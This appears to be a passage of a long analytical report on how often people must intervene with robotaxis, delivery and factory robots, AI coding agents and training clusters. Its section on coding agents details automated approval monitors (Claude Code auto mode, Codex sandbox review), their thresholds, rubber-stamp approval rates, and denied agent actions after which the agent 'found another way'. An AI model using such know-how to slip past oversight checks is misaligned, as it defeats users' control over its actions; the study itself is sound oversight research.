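Under the new rules, companies with testing or deployment permits must report crashes, total miles, system failures that make a test driver take over, and "vehicle immobilizations", in which a driverless vehicle stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. For vehicles under testing permits, companies must also report hard braking on faster roads.

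For each immobilization, the company must report how many minutes the vehicle stood still, what staff tried before they moved it by hand, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on railway tracks, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). It must also report whether several of its vehicles got stuck at the same time, which could reveal correlated faults that a yearly average would hide.

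A stop does not count as an immobilization if a remote agent's advice gets the car moving again. The DMV therefore counts only the cases in which remote assistance failed, which are far rarer than those in which it worked.

The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger service, has a broader measure. Its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) introduced reports on "stoppage events", with a two-minute threshold. Companies in the commission's pilot programme must file these reports once they exceed 300 passenger trips in a quarter.

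The two definitions can give very different totals for the same day. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppage events in the affected area. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, so people had to retrieve a car at most 63 times. Some of those cars were parked out of traffic, so even fewer would have counted as immobilizations under the DMV's later definition.

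Waymo released that total voluntarily and still claims confidentiality for its regular stoppage data. Zoox's filings are more open. Platform Aeronaut, a website that tracks the commission's data, lists 935 rows of stoppages and 50,433 rows of trips for Zoox's driverless cars in the second quarter of 2026. If each row is one event, that is one stoppage for every 54 trip records.

However, the commission also lists unfulfilled trips in a separate row. Zoox reported only 36,451 trips in those three months, including a few hundred with a test driver, which would mean about one stoppage for every 39 trips. Some stops may have happened while the cars were empty, and the figure omits shorter stops. It is still one of the closest figures to a public intervention rate for a robotaxi service.

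Since 1 July 2026, California has also required robotaxi companies to answer an emergency line within 30 seconds whenever their driverless cars are on public roads. Remote assistants and remote drivers must hold a driving licence, although the DMV accepts foreign ones.

### Delivery robots in Seoul

Baemin, a South Korean food delivery service, has published more about its operators' workload than any of the robotaxi companies. It began delivering groceries in Seoul's Gangnam district in February 2025 with four robots. In December 2026 it reported that more than 20 robots were completing 99.2% of their travel distance without human intervention, and that interventions per delivery had fallen to about an eighth of their initial level.

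The Korea Times headline *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* is wrong, because the 99.2% is a share of distance, not journeys. The robots drive more than 7,000 km a month autonomously. If that is 99.2% of the total, they cover about another 56 km with human intervention. If a typical intervention lasted for 50 metres and a typical delivery required 3 km of driving, including the return (both figures are invented), the robots would need about 1,100 interventions for 2,300 deliveries, or nearly one for every two deliveries.

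Although each delivery needs much less help than before, the total number of interventions has grown. Baemin did not publish the number of deliveries, but one can estimate its growth from distance. Monthly autonomous distance rose from 56 km to 7,000 km, a factor of 125. The average distance per order rose by 17%, so the number of deliveries grew by a factor of about 107. With an eighth as many interventions per delivery, the total changed by a factor of

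125 / 1.17 / 8 ≈ 13.

This estimate is approximate because the 17% increase covers March 2025 to October 2026 rather than the whole period since launch, and because the calculation assumes that autonomous distance per order grew as fast as total distance per order. Baemin also rounded most of the figures. But the estimate would have to be wrong by more than a factor of ten for the total to have fallen.

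Meanwhile, the number of robots per operator rose from two or three to more than 20. At launch, four robots needed about two operators. One operator can now oversee 20 robots, which together need 13 times as many interventions as the original four.

The fall in interventions per delivery cannot explain this by itself. Each robot drove about 14 km a month at first and now drives about 350 km. It needs roughly 2.7 times as many interventions a month as it did then, because the extra work outweighs the improvement in the software. If the number of interventions had limited how many robots an operator could serve, each operator would now be able to serve fewer.

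At first, one Baemin operator had to watch two or three robots continuously, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. The operators' attention was the limit, as it was for the floor operators in *HELP*. Baemin removed that limit by having the robots detect their own problems. Operators no longer have to watch, because the system passes on only the situations that need remote action.

If interventions were the only limit, one operator might be able to handle well over 20 robots. Driving 56 km a month at a walking pace of 5 km/h would take about 11 hours. The service runs for 14 hours a day, or roughly 420 hours a month, so one operator would spend less than 3% of that time driving. Operators also need time to understand each scene, and they may help robots that are standing still, so they must be busy for more of the time than this.

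The new arrangement depends on robots detecting when they need help. An operator who receives only assigned tasks will not see a robot that is going the wrong way without requesting help, which an operator watching three robots could have noticed. Baemin's figures do not show how often this happens, but the average time from dispatch to pickup fell by 17% even as trips got longer, so undetected problems have not made the service slower overall.

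### Factory robots

Records from factory robots that run on learned models are harder to find, and companies tend to report how often a task succeeds instead of how often someone had to help. In 2025, Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, described one of the longer deployments. Its robots loaded sheet-metal parts for welding at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. By Figure's count, they ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts.

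Figure's targets were to place over 99% of parts correctly in each shift and to need no interventions. At 72 parts an hour, a robot loads 720 in a ten-hour shift, so it could misplace seven and still meet the accuracy target. To also meet the intervention target, it would have to correct all seven itself. These are only targets, so the number of times someone actually stepped in remains unclear.

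Success rates make factory robots look more independent than they are because the tasks are so short. The robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* reached a 98.3% success rate at packaging phones. At a hypothetical pace of two attempts a minute, each robot would still fail about twice an hour. A line of 96 such robots would have nearly 200 failures an hour, and if each failure took 30 seconds to fix, the line would need more than one and a half people working continuously.

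Operator time per running hour is a fairer way to compare machines than success rates or distances. Waymo's cars received at most 2.2 minutes of operator time per running hour, under the speed assumption above. The robot in Qiao and colleagues' test-tube experiment needed about 1.8 minutes. For Baemin's robots, remote driving alone took about half a minute. These figures are an upper limit, a short laboratory measurement and a partial estimate, so they cannot be used to rank the machines, but they suggest that a robot at a bench can need about as much of a person's time as a car in city traffic.

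### Doors, tows and sleeping passengers

A Waymo car will not drive with a door open, and remote operators cannot close it. Some passengers leave without shutting their door properly, so the company pays someone nearby to do it. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance* reports that tow-truck drivers who find these jobs through an app called Honk can earn more than $20 per door. The car can also play a message asking passers-by to close the door, which costs Waymo nothing.

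Closing a car door takes a second or two, but the servicing time includes travel to the car. Waymo does not share the exact location of a stuck car, and one tow operator reported spending between ten minutes and an hour looking for one. Some cars run out of charge before they reach a charger. Waymo offers $60 to $80 for a tow, but the cars have all-wheel drive and need a flatbed truck, which normally costs much more.

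The $20 paid to have a door closed would buy 40 minutes of a remote agent's time at $30 an hour, which is the most that 23 average rides could use at the staffing ceiling. Each door-closing is an expensive intervention, though Waymo says open doors are rare. If one ride in 100 ended with a paid door-closing, the cost would average 20 cents per ride. Doors that close by motor would remove this work, and Waymo's future cars may have them.

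More people work at the depots than answer requests. Jalopnik reports about 70 staff per depot, who park, charge and clean the cars and fix technical problems. A contractor at one San Francisco depot earned $29 an hour after a week of training. Most of this work is maintenance, not intervention, because the cars are out of service, so a company can have very few interventions per ride and still employ many people to keep its cars on the road.

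Other help comes from people who do not work for the company. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a passenger who fell asleep on the way home from a party and woke to find Los Angeles firefighters opening the robotaxi's door to ask if he was all right. A taxi driver would have woken him. The city paid for the firefighters' time, so this cost of running the car without a driver would not appear in the company's staffing figures.

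## Usage logs from AI coding agents

Developers of coding agents have published a good deal about how often people intervene, while robotaxi companies keep their intervention rates secret. Interventions are much easier to count for coding agents than for robots because coding agents log every action and reply.

### How a person enters a turn

Work with a coding agent proceeds in turns. The user types a request, and the model chooses an action, such as reading a file, editing code or running a command. The software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next action. The turn ends when the model writes a reply and stops. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code. A typical session had about four turns, and each request led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than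 100.

A user can intervene during an agent's turn in three ways: by accepting or rejecting an approval prompt, by interrupting the agent while it is working, or by answering a question the agent has stopped to ask.

Users also correct the agent after seeing the result of a finished turn. Researchers disagree about whether to count these corrections, because in a log they can look like any other request. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) counts every comment that a developer addresses to the agent about its proposed code. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses data from companies that run Claude Code, cannot distinguish an interruption from a user adding information. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

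Averages per session can also mislead. In the public traces of Claude and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) that SyFI TraceLab analysed, sessions averaged 10.1 requests, but at least half contained just one. A few very long sessions pull up the average.

### Anthropic's study of February 2026

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the main source on how people supervise coding agents in ordinary use. It draws on 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, separate samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns, and 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. To protect privacy, a model rather than a person read and classified the records.

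Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Anthropic suggests that the decline was partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which changed the mix of people and tasks.

In the study's data on Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. The agent probably became more independent, but the size of the change is uncertain. If staff had started opening a new session for each small task, the average would have fallen without any improvement in the agent. The success rate also covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention average covers sessions in general. If the number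 of sessions grew by more than 64% over those months, the total number of interventions rose.

Among all users, those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions.

These figures include only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have supervised the agent differently from the start, so the figures do not show that experience alone changes people's habits.

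The table gives the most common reasons for stops on each side.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
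| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

People clearly corrected the agent or supplied something it lacked in only about a third of interruptions. Many of the other interruptions came from people who were tired of waiting or already had what they needed. The number of interruptions is therefore a poor measure of how many errors people catch.

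The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it asked questions more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but adds that the model may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

### Active monitoring or less checking

Anthropic thinks users change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users check each action before the agent takes it, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Rejecting a permission prompt and interrupting a turn both stop the agent, so some interruptions probably replace rejections as the prompts disappear.

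The same figures are compatible with people having largely stopped checking. If users interrupt 9% of turns at random, about two-thirds of four-turn sessions will have no interruptions. Experienced users may also have longer turns, which give them more to interrupt. In Anthropic's later study of expertise, each request set off about five actions in sessions with novices and 12 in sessions with experts. That study rated people's knowledge of the task rather than their experience with the tool. But if the same gap held here, experienced users would interrupt less often per action than new users, once per 133 actions compared with once per 100.

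Data from agents that other companies built show a similar pattern. Anthropic's model classified 87% of actions on the simplest tasks as having some human involvement, but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people may stop doing it on the tasks where errors are hardest to spot.

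The logs cannot settle the question because they do not record whether users are paying attention. A user who reads every line and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who is away from the computer. Interruption rates for only the auto-approved sessions would help, but the share of errors that users let through would be most useful. Measuring that share requires knowing where the errors were, as the experimenters did when they planted dangerous commands for 1,053 testers.

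Anthropic lists other limits. The study covers only the company's own models, and the detailed findings come from one product, Claude Code, which people use overwhelmingly for software that they can often check by running it. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in auto-approval may be people changing a setting they had never wanted. The growing user base also makes trends harder to interpret.

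### Independent logs

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from over 700 public code repositories whose developers had agreed to share their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. The agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, whereas Anthropic found that the agent asked more often than users interrupted.

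Part of the gap may come from different definitions of a clarification. Baumann and colleagues' example is a call to the agent's built-in question tool, whereas Anthropic's model-generated count seems to include ordinary replies that ended with a choice or a request. The users also differ. Baumann and colleagues' sample is early adopters working on public code, and about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool.

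In *SWE-chat*, users rejected the agent's work, corrected it or reported a failure after about 46% of requests, ten times as often as they interrupted the agent. Most of the supervision visible in these logs therefore happens after the agent has finished its turn, so a study that counts only approvals and interruptions misses most of it.

This rate was about the same in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code (the code users saved to the project). But an automated scan found 3.8 times as many new security weaknesses per line in these users' commits as in commits that people wrote alone. The projects may have differed in other ways, so the agent's role may not explain the whole gap. Still, people who often object to an agent's work can miss many of its mistakes.

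*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) combined part of the *SWE-chat* data with other logs, for a total of 20,574 sessions. Only 9% of the misunderstandings it found were visibly resolved, and in 91% of those cases the user had explicitly corrected the agent. Where the logs showed no resolution, the user may have given up, fixed the code by hand or moved on. The 91% figure may overstate how much agents depend on users, because the method could find only misunderstandings that a user had objected to. The overall rate of misunderstandings fell over time.

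Jellyfish Research measured supervision as the share of a turn's duration in which the user was active. Of the longest 0.1% of turns, 83% had an active user for 30% of the time or less, compared with 9% of turns outside the longest 10%. Much of this difference follows from the definition of a turn. A turn in this data ends when the user next types something, so it can last for hours only if the user leaves the agent alone. Agents were also idle for some of those hours. One spent over three hours waiting for an automated build and test process.

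### Why people reject plans and approve commands

Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. By August the figure was 97%. However, Anthropic reported that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

Human input was similarly concentrated around plans in Baumann and colleagues' logs. Handing over a plan made up only 0.1% of the agent's actions but was the last action in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. Some of these interruptions may simply be users rejecting the plan.

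Users have good reasons to treat requests to approve a plan differently from requests to run a single command. They know what they want the agent to build, so they can judge a plan quickly, and rejecting it early prevents a lot of wasted work. A single command is harder to judge and usually harmless. In Anthropic's study of expertise, people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. Users may also reject a reasonable plan to add a detail, so a rejection doesn't always mean the plan was bad.

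Anthropic argues that a 97% approval rate suggests many people click without reading, but the rate alone is weak evidence, because a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 99% were harmless. The experiment with planted commands is much better evidence that people were not reading.

Many users had already stopped approving most actions. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, which lets the agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly broad rules among a sizable minority of OpenAI staff. For these people, an automated check would replace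 a setting that let almost everything through, rather than a human reviewer.

### Dividing approvals between software and people

Anthropic introduced its automated check, auto mode, as a research preview in March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. By December, it was also the default on other plans for interactive terminal sessions running a recent version, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

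Anthropic divides the work into three levels before a person becomes involved:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, along with any narrow exceptions the user has set.
2. The agent can edit files inside the project without a check, because the user can review and undo those edits later.
3. A second model reviews everything else, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

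The second model first makes a quick decision that errs on the side of blocking. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, this step alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The model then reconsiders the flagged actions, which reduced the share to 0.4%. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision.

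Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. In an unattended run, it ends the process instead.

With these limits, isolated mistakes by the check rarely bring in a person. If the check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, the agent would take about 5,000 of them to reach 20 blocks. If the mistakes were independent, a run of three blocks would start at only about one in 16 million harmless actions. They probably are not independent, because an agent that has just failed to do something tends to try something similar. The person therefore mostly returns when the check has repeatedly blocked what the agent is trying to do, and has to work out whether the blocks were correct.

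A few decisions still go to a person even when the check is on, including questions the agent asks the user and any command for which the user has explicitly requested a prompt. By default, no mode automatically approves deleting certain critical folders.

OpenAI introduced a similar system for Codex in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area in which it can act freely, and needs approval only for actions that reach outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions by agents at OpenAI:

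| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Needed review | 720 |
| Approved by the second model | 713 |
| Denied, after which the agent found another way | 4 |
| Denied, after which the agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

The sandbox handles 93% of actions without judgement by a person or a model. Under manual approval, each of the remaining 720 would have interrupted someone, but the second model reduces these requests to three. That model approves 99% of the requests it reviews, an even higher rate than that of Claude Code's users, although the two products require approval for different actions.

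Users can also choose which actions need their approval, and some keep it for actions that could affect other people or a running service. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies that had adopted auto mode. One returns to manual review when the agent reviews a colleague's code. Another checks each action by hand when the agent is working on live infrastructure, and a third has set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages. Anthropic chose these customers for its own website, so they are probably more satisfied and more careful than average.

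### Running several agents at once

Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. In the utilisation formula, that increase lets one operator serve nine times as many machines, if each intervention takes as long as before. This is doubtful here, because the quick approvals have gone and the remaining requests probably need more thought. The formula also leaves out the time people spend reading finished code.

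*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that during one week in June 2026, about 64% of individual Codex users and 67% of users at organisations other than OpenAI never ran two agents at once. At OpenAI, only 11% of users never did, and nearly 29% ran five or more at once at some point. OpenAI staff have no usage limits and know the tools unusually well, so their usage may show what is possible rather than what is typical.

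The heaviest 1% of users at OpenAI ran at least 71 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock or nine running through an eight-hour working day. These figures indicate how many agents people start. They can't be used to estimate fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise effectively, because Johnston and colleagues did not measure how well anyone supervised the agents.

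An engineer at Nuro told Vorwerck that he usually has three or four sessions open and checks in when needed. He once started an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and proposed three code changes. Nobody had to approve a command overnight, but someone still had to decide in the morning whether to accept the changes.

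## Fault records: broken parts and wrong decisions by learned models

Intervention counts do not show what went wrong. A robot that jams once an hour and one that chooses the wrong lane once an hour have the same count, but they require very different work from an operator. A jam is a mechanical fault, the failure of a physical part or material. Choosing the wrong lane is a learned-model fault, in which a trained model decides wrongly or fails to decide even though its hardware and code work as intended. Neither category includes ordinary programming errors.

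The table shows the contrast one might expect between a failed chip and a misjudged road closure, but fault records support some rows much better than others.

| | Dead chip | Misjudged road closure |
|---|---|---|
| Can the machine detect it? | Yes, it reports an error | No, it carries on |
| Does it recur on retry? | Yes, until someone replaces the chip | Yes, because the model decides the same way again |
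| Does it strike machines separately or together? | Separately | Together, because they share a model |
| What does the operator do? | Swaps the machine | Judges what it should have done |
| What is a lasting repair? | A new part | A better model on every machine |

### Interruptions in training clusters

The most detailed records of hardware faults come from the computing clusters that train AI models. Thousands of GPUs, the chips that do the calculations, each work on part of a training step and then exchange results, so one failed chip can stop all of them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that when Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs, the job stopped 466 times in 54 days. Forty-seven of these stops were planned. The other 419 happened about once every three hours, and Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The job needed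 significant manual work only three times.

Software handled the rest. In a typical recovery, it detects an error, stops the job and replaces the faulty machine with a spare. It then loads the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state, and repeats the training done since that checkpoint.

Smaller teams have done some of these steps by hand. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week during training on 480 GPUs. The team kept four spare machines for the 60 in use. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) reports that someone had to resubmit the job after every error, although the cluster's scheduler could have queued the next run automatically.

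A manual restart is expensive on a large cluster because every GPU sits idle until it is done. At a hypothetical price of $2 per GPU per hour, 100,000 idle GPUs cost about $3,300 a minute.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) has since listed 678 unexpected interruptions in a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, and again 78% came from hardware. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If every server held eight GPUs, the Llama 3 rate was about 3.8, so the newer cluster was interrupted only slightly more often (9.2 times a day instead of 7.8) despite being twice as large.

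That improvement did not carry over to 100,000 GPUs, where Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole job took up to ten minutes, which left 44% of the time for training. They divided the cluster into groups that train separately and regularly combine their results. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, which raises the share of time spent training to 80%.

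Meta did not define "significant" manual work for Llama 3, so the count of three may omit many small interventions. Technicians must also repair the machines the software removes, but this is maintenance, like cleaning and charging robotaxis.

### Hardware faults that raise no error

Some hardware faults give no clear signal. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, classified the incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months. Most came with an error message, which the company's software typically detected within about a minute. In about 11%, the job hung, slowed down or produced impossible numbers with no sign of where the fault was. A hung job may write nothing to its logs until a timer runs out after 30 or 60 minutes.

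Fault records that start from error codes miss failures that produce no code. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, relies mainly on codes from the GPU driver and does not cover failures outside them. Such records can therefore overstate how well a cluster detects its own faults.

Silent data corruption is the hardest of these faults to find because the defective chip returns a wrong result, reports no error and keeps running. The GPUs combine their results, so one wrong number can spread through the whole model. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta blamed silent corruption for six of the Llama 3 interruptions, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models.

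Salpekar and colleagues describe a case in which 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Engineers worked out which server held those parameters and tested it. Corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 of the 678 interruptions in that job. Investigating these errors took from several hours to several days, while software dealt with most other kinds of failure.

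Wan and colleagues found that the chip maker's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of silent corruption. Their system can instead look for the faulty machine by rerunning the job on different groups of machines. Suppose one of 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, is corrupting results. The system first makes six groups of four consecutive machines, and only the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. It then groups every sixth machine together, and only the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Machine 13 is the only one in both failing groups, so it is the faulty one. In ByteDance's largest jobs, only 1.23% of failures needed this procedure.

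Silent corruption shows that the first row of the table is too simple. Engineers can still find the fault by comparing machines, because a healthy machine can reproduce the right answer to a calculation. But if a model misreads a lane closure, a second copy would probably misread it too.

### Wrong decisions without a warning

Reports from test drivers are the oldest large record of errors by self-driving software. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) examined 5,328 disengagements that companies had reported to California. The 144 test cars had driven 1,116,605 miles, so the automated mode ended about once every 210 miles.

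*Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021) covers the reports from 2014 to 2020. Test drivers initiated more than 80% of the disengagements, and more than 75% came from errors in the car's perception, localisation, planning or control. At least 55% must therefore have involved both an error by the car's system and a test driver ending the automated mode.

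The cars might still have detected these problems themselves, since a careful driver takes over before the software has had much chance to. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that drivers may also take over less often as they come to trust a car, even if the software has not improved.

Recall filings are more informative about individual errors, because they describe what the car detected and what it did next. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Waymo stated that on faster roads its cars might detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping.

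An earlier filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes cars that stopped for a school bus and set off again while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up buses. According to the company, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the software could treat the waiting car as blocking the bus and move it. The sensors for detecting people and avoiding collisions worked throughout.

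In both cases the car had detected the hazard and then chosen the wrong response, so a check of the sensors would have found nothing wrong.

Models sometimes signal uncertainty, as when Waymo's cars request help at dark traffic signals or coding agents ask for clarification. But these requests don't reveal mistakes that a model makes with high confidence.

Records of failures by AI agents are less complete than cluster logs, because a training job that stops leaves a log entry, whereas an agent's mistake is recorded only if someone notices it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies public incidents from 2016 to 2026, acknowledges that failures caught inside organisations or never noticed rarely appear in its data, so its counts do not show how common any kind of failure is in practice. Comparing more and less autonomous agents is also difficult, because most incidents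 with highly autonomous agents are recent and involve more capable systems.

### Faults that follow a machine or a situation

Retrying is a poor way to tell the two kinds of fault apart, because many mechanical faults do not recur immediately, and wrong decisions may not either. Restarting the job resolved 22.70% of failures in ByteDance's largest jobs, often because a network connection had dropped only briefly. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a coding agent may get the same task right the second time. A robotaxi may find its way when the traffic around it changes, as most of Waymo's stopped cars did in the San Francisco blackout.

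The two kinds of fault are easier to tell apart over weeks, because mechanical faults tend to recur on the same machine and learned-model faults in the same kind of situation. Salpekar and colleagues traced their 37 numerical interruptions to seven servers. Waymo's school-bus violations involved different cars, in Atlanta and Austin, that had met the same kind of situation.

Engineers can test whether a broken part caused an error by replaying the recorded situation on a healthy machine and seeing whether the error disappears. Meta uses a similar test for silent corruption. Its servers train on identical data with identical operations, and any server that gets a different result is suspect. The test is imperfect because some corruption depends on temperature or on the particular numbers in the calculation.

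The same difference largely determines whether faults happen at the same time. ByteDance treats machine failures as independent when it decides how many spares to keep ready. On that assumption, four spare machines are enough for a job on 1,024 machines about 99% of the time. But a failed network switch can take out 32 machines at once. In Meta's newer cluster, solid-state drives that seemed to fail one by one had stopped accepting data because of a shared firmware error. Hot weather can also affect a whole cluster. Llama 3's training slowed by 1–2% around midday because higher temperatures affected the GPUs' speed.

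All the cars in a fleet may share a weakness in a learned model, but only those that meet the situation make the mistake. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The recall that followed covered 3,871 vehicles, all of which had the weakness, although 99.8% of them did not make this mistake that day.

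### The operator's part

Operators of a training cluster rarely have to deal with ordinary breakdowns, and the cluster's design is as much the reason as the type of fault. Its machines are interchangeable, and a job can restart from a checkpoint. A robotaxi's flat tyre is also a mechanical fault, but it needs a crew because a spare car can't be swapped in for one that is on the road with a passenger inside. A coding agent's bad edit is a learned-model fault, yet a user may be able to undo it by restoring the file. Comparing clusters with robotaxis therefore exaggerates how much less human work mechanical faults need than learned-model faults.

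Training can also go wrong in ways that replacing a machine won't fix. The model's error, called the loss, normally falls during training, but it sometimes rises suddenly. The cause may be a corrupt calculation, unusual data, a programming error or poor settings. ByteDance's software treats a fivefold increase as a sign of a fault and tests the hardware. If the machines pass and neither a restart nor a return to earlier code helps, people may have to decide whether to skip the troublesome data or change a setting, such as how much the model adjusts at each step.

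How often this happens varies a lot. Meta saw few sudden rises while training Llama 3 and never had to intervene to correct one. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes training on a new type of chip, lists three cases of unstable training that took much longer to explain:

| Cause | Time to diagnose | Training time lost |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical error in the software for one calculation | 4 days | 0.03 days |
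| Unsuitable training settings | 11 days | 0.4 days |
| Unsuitable starting values in part of the network | 14 days | 15 days |

None of these failures was a broken part. Diagnosing a failure can take people far longer than the computing time it wastes. In the first case, engineers spent four days explaining a failure that had wasted about 43 minutes of training. These are selected cases, so they do not show how long a typical diagnosis takes.

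People also stop healthy jobs to improve them. Wan and colleagues count 9,582 restarts for changes to code or data, which is 17.3% of all incidents. These restarts are interventions because they change what the system does, even though no fault caused them.

An operator can correct one robotaxi's decision, such as which lane to use, without preventing the next car from making the same mistake. After the May incidents, a Waymo safety committee restricted the fleet's freeway driving until engineers had found and addressed the causes. The later remedy included new software and more capability for remote assistance. Remote agents can help limit the harm once a car has entered a construction zone, while restricting where the fleet drives prevents further entries.

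### The November 2026 recalls

Replacing a dead chip is a lasting repair for that chip's failure. A wrong decision by a learned model can be much harder to repair, as Waymo's attempts to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes show.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events, cars pass ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes. |
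| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area. Waymo restricts freeway driving again. |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software of every driverless car, and resumes freeway driving on 25 June. |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents occur. On 6 November, Waymo narrows where its cars may drive. |
| 9 November | Three cars enter another closed area. |
| Mid-November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo suspends freeway trips nationwide. |
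| 19 November | Waymo files a recall while still working on a permanent remedy. |

The June update was meant to recognise construction zones better. It was also meant to give them more weight against other freeway hazards, because some cars had entered a closed lane while avoiding something else. The change on 6 November also fell short, as three entries followed on 9 November (Infobae, *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU*, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 autumn incidents.

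These counts show that an update can reach every car within two weeks and still leave the problem unsolved. The June update may still have helped, but Waymo's fleet was growing, and nobody can tell whether the rate of such errors rose or fell without knowing how many freeway kilometres the cars drove.

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, concerning intersections where a person directs traffic. Each recall covered 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* describes the collision in May that led to the second recall. A car correctly stopped at an officer's signal, but crossing traffic then hid the officer. When the space ahead cleared, the car drove off without permission and hit a vehicle that had been out of sight. Waymo found that its software did not reliably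 keep following an instruction once the person who gave it was hidden.

An update for this fault had reached the fleet by 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. When Waymo announced the two recalls, only the traffic-control recall had a finished remedy. The temporary remedy for closed freeway lanes was to keep the cars off freeways.

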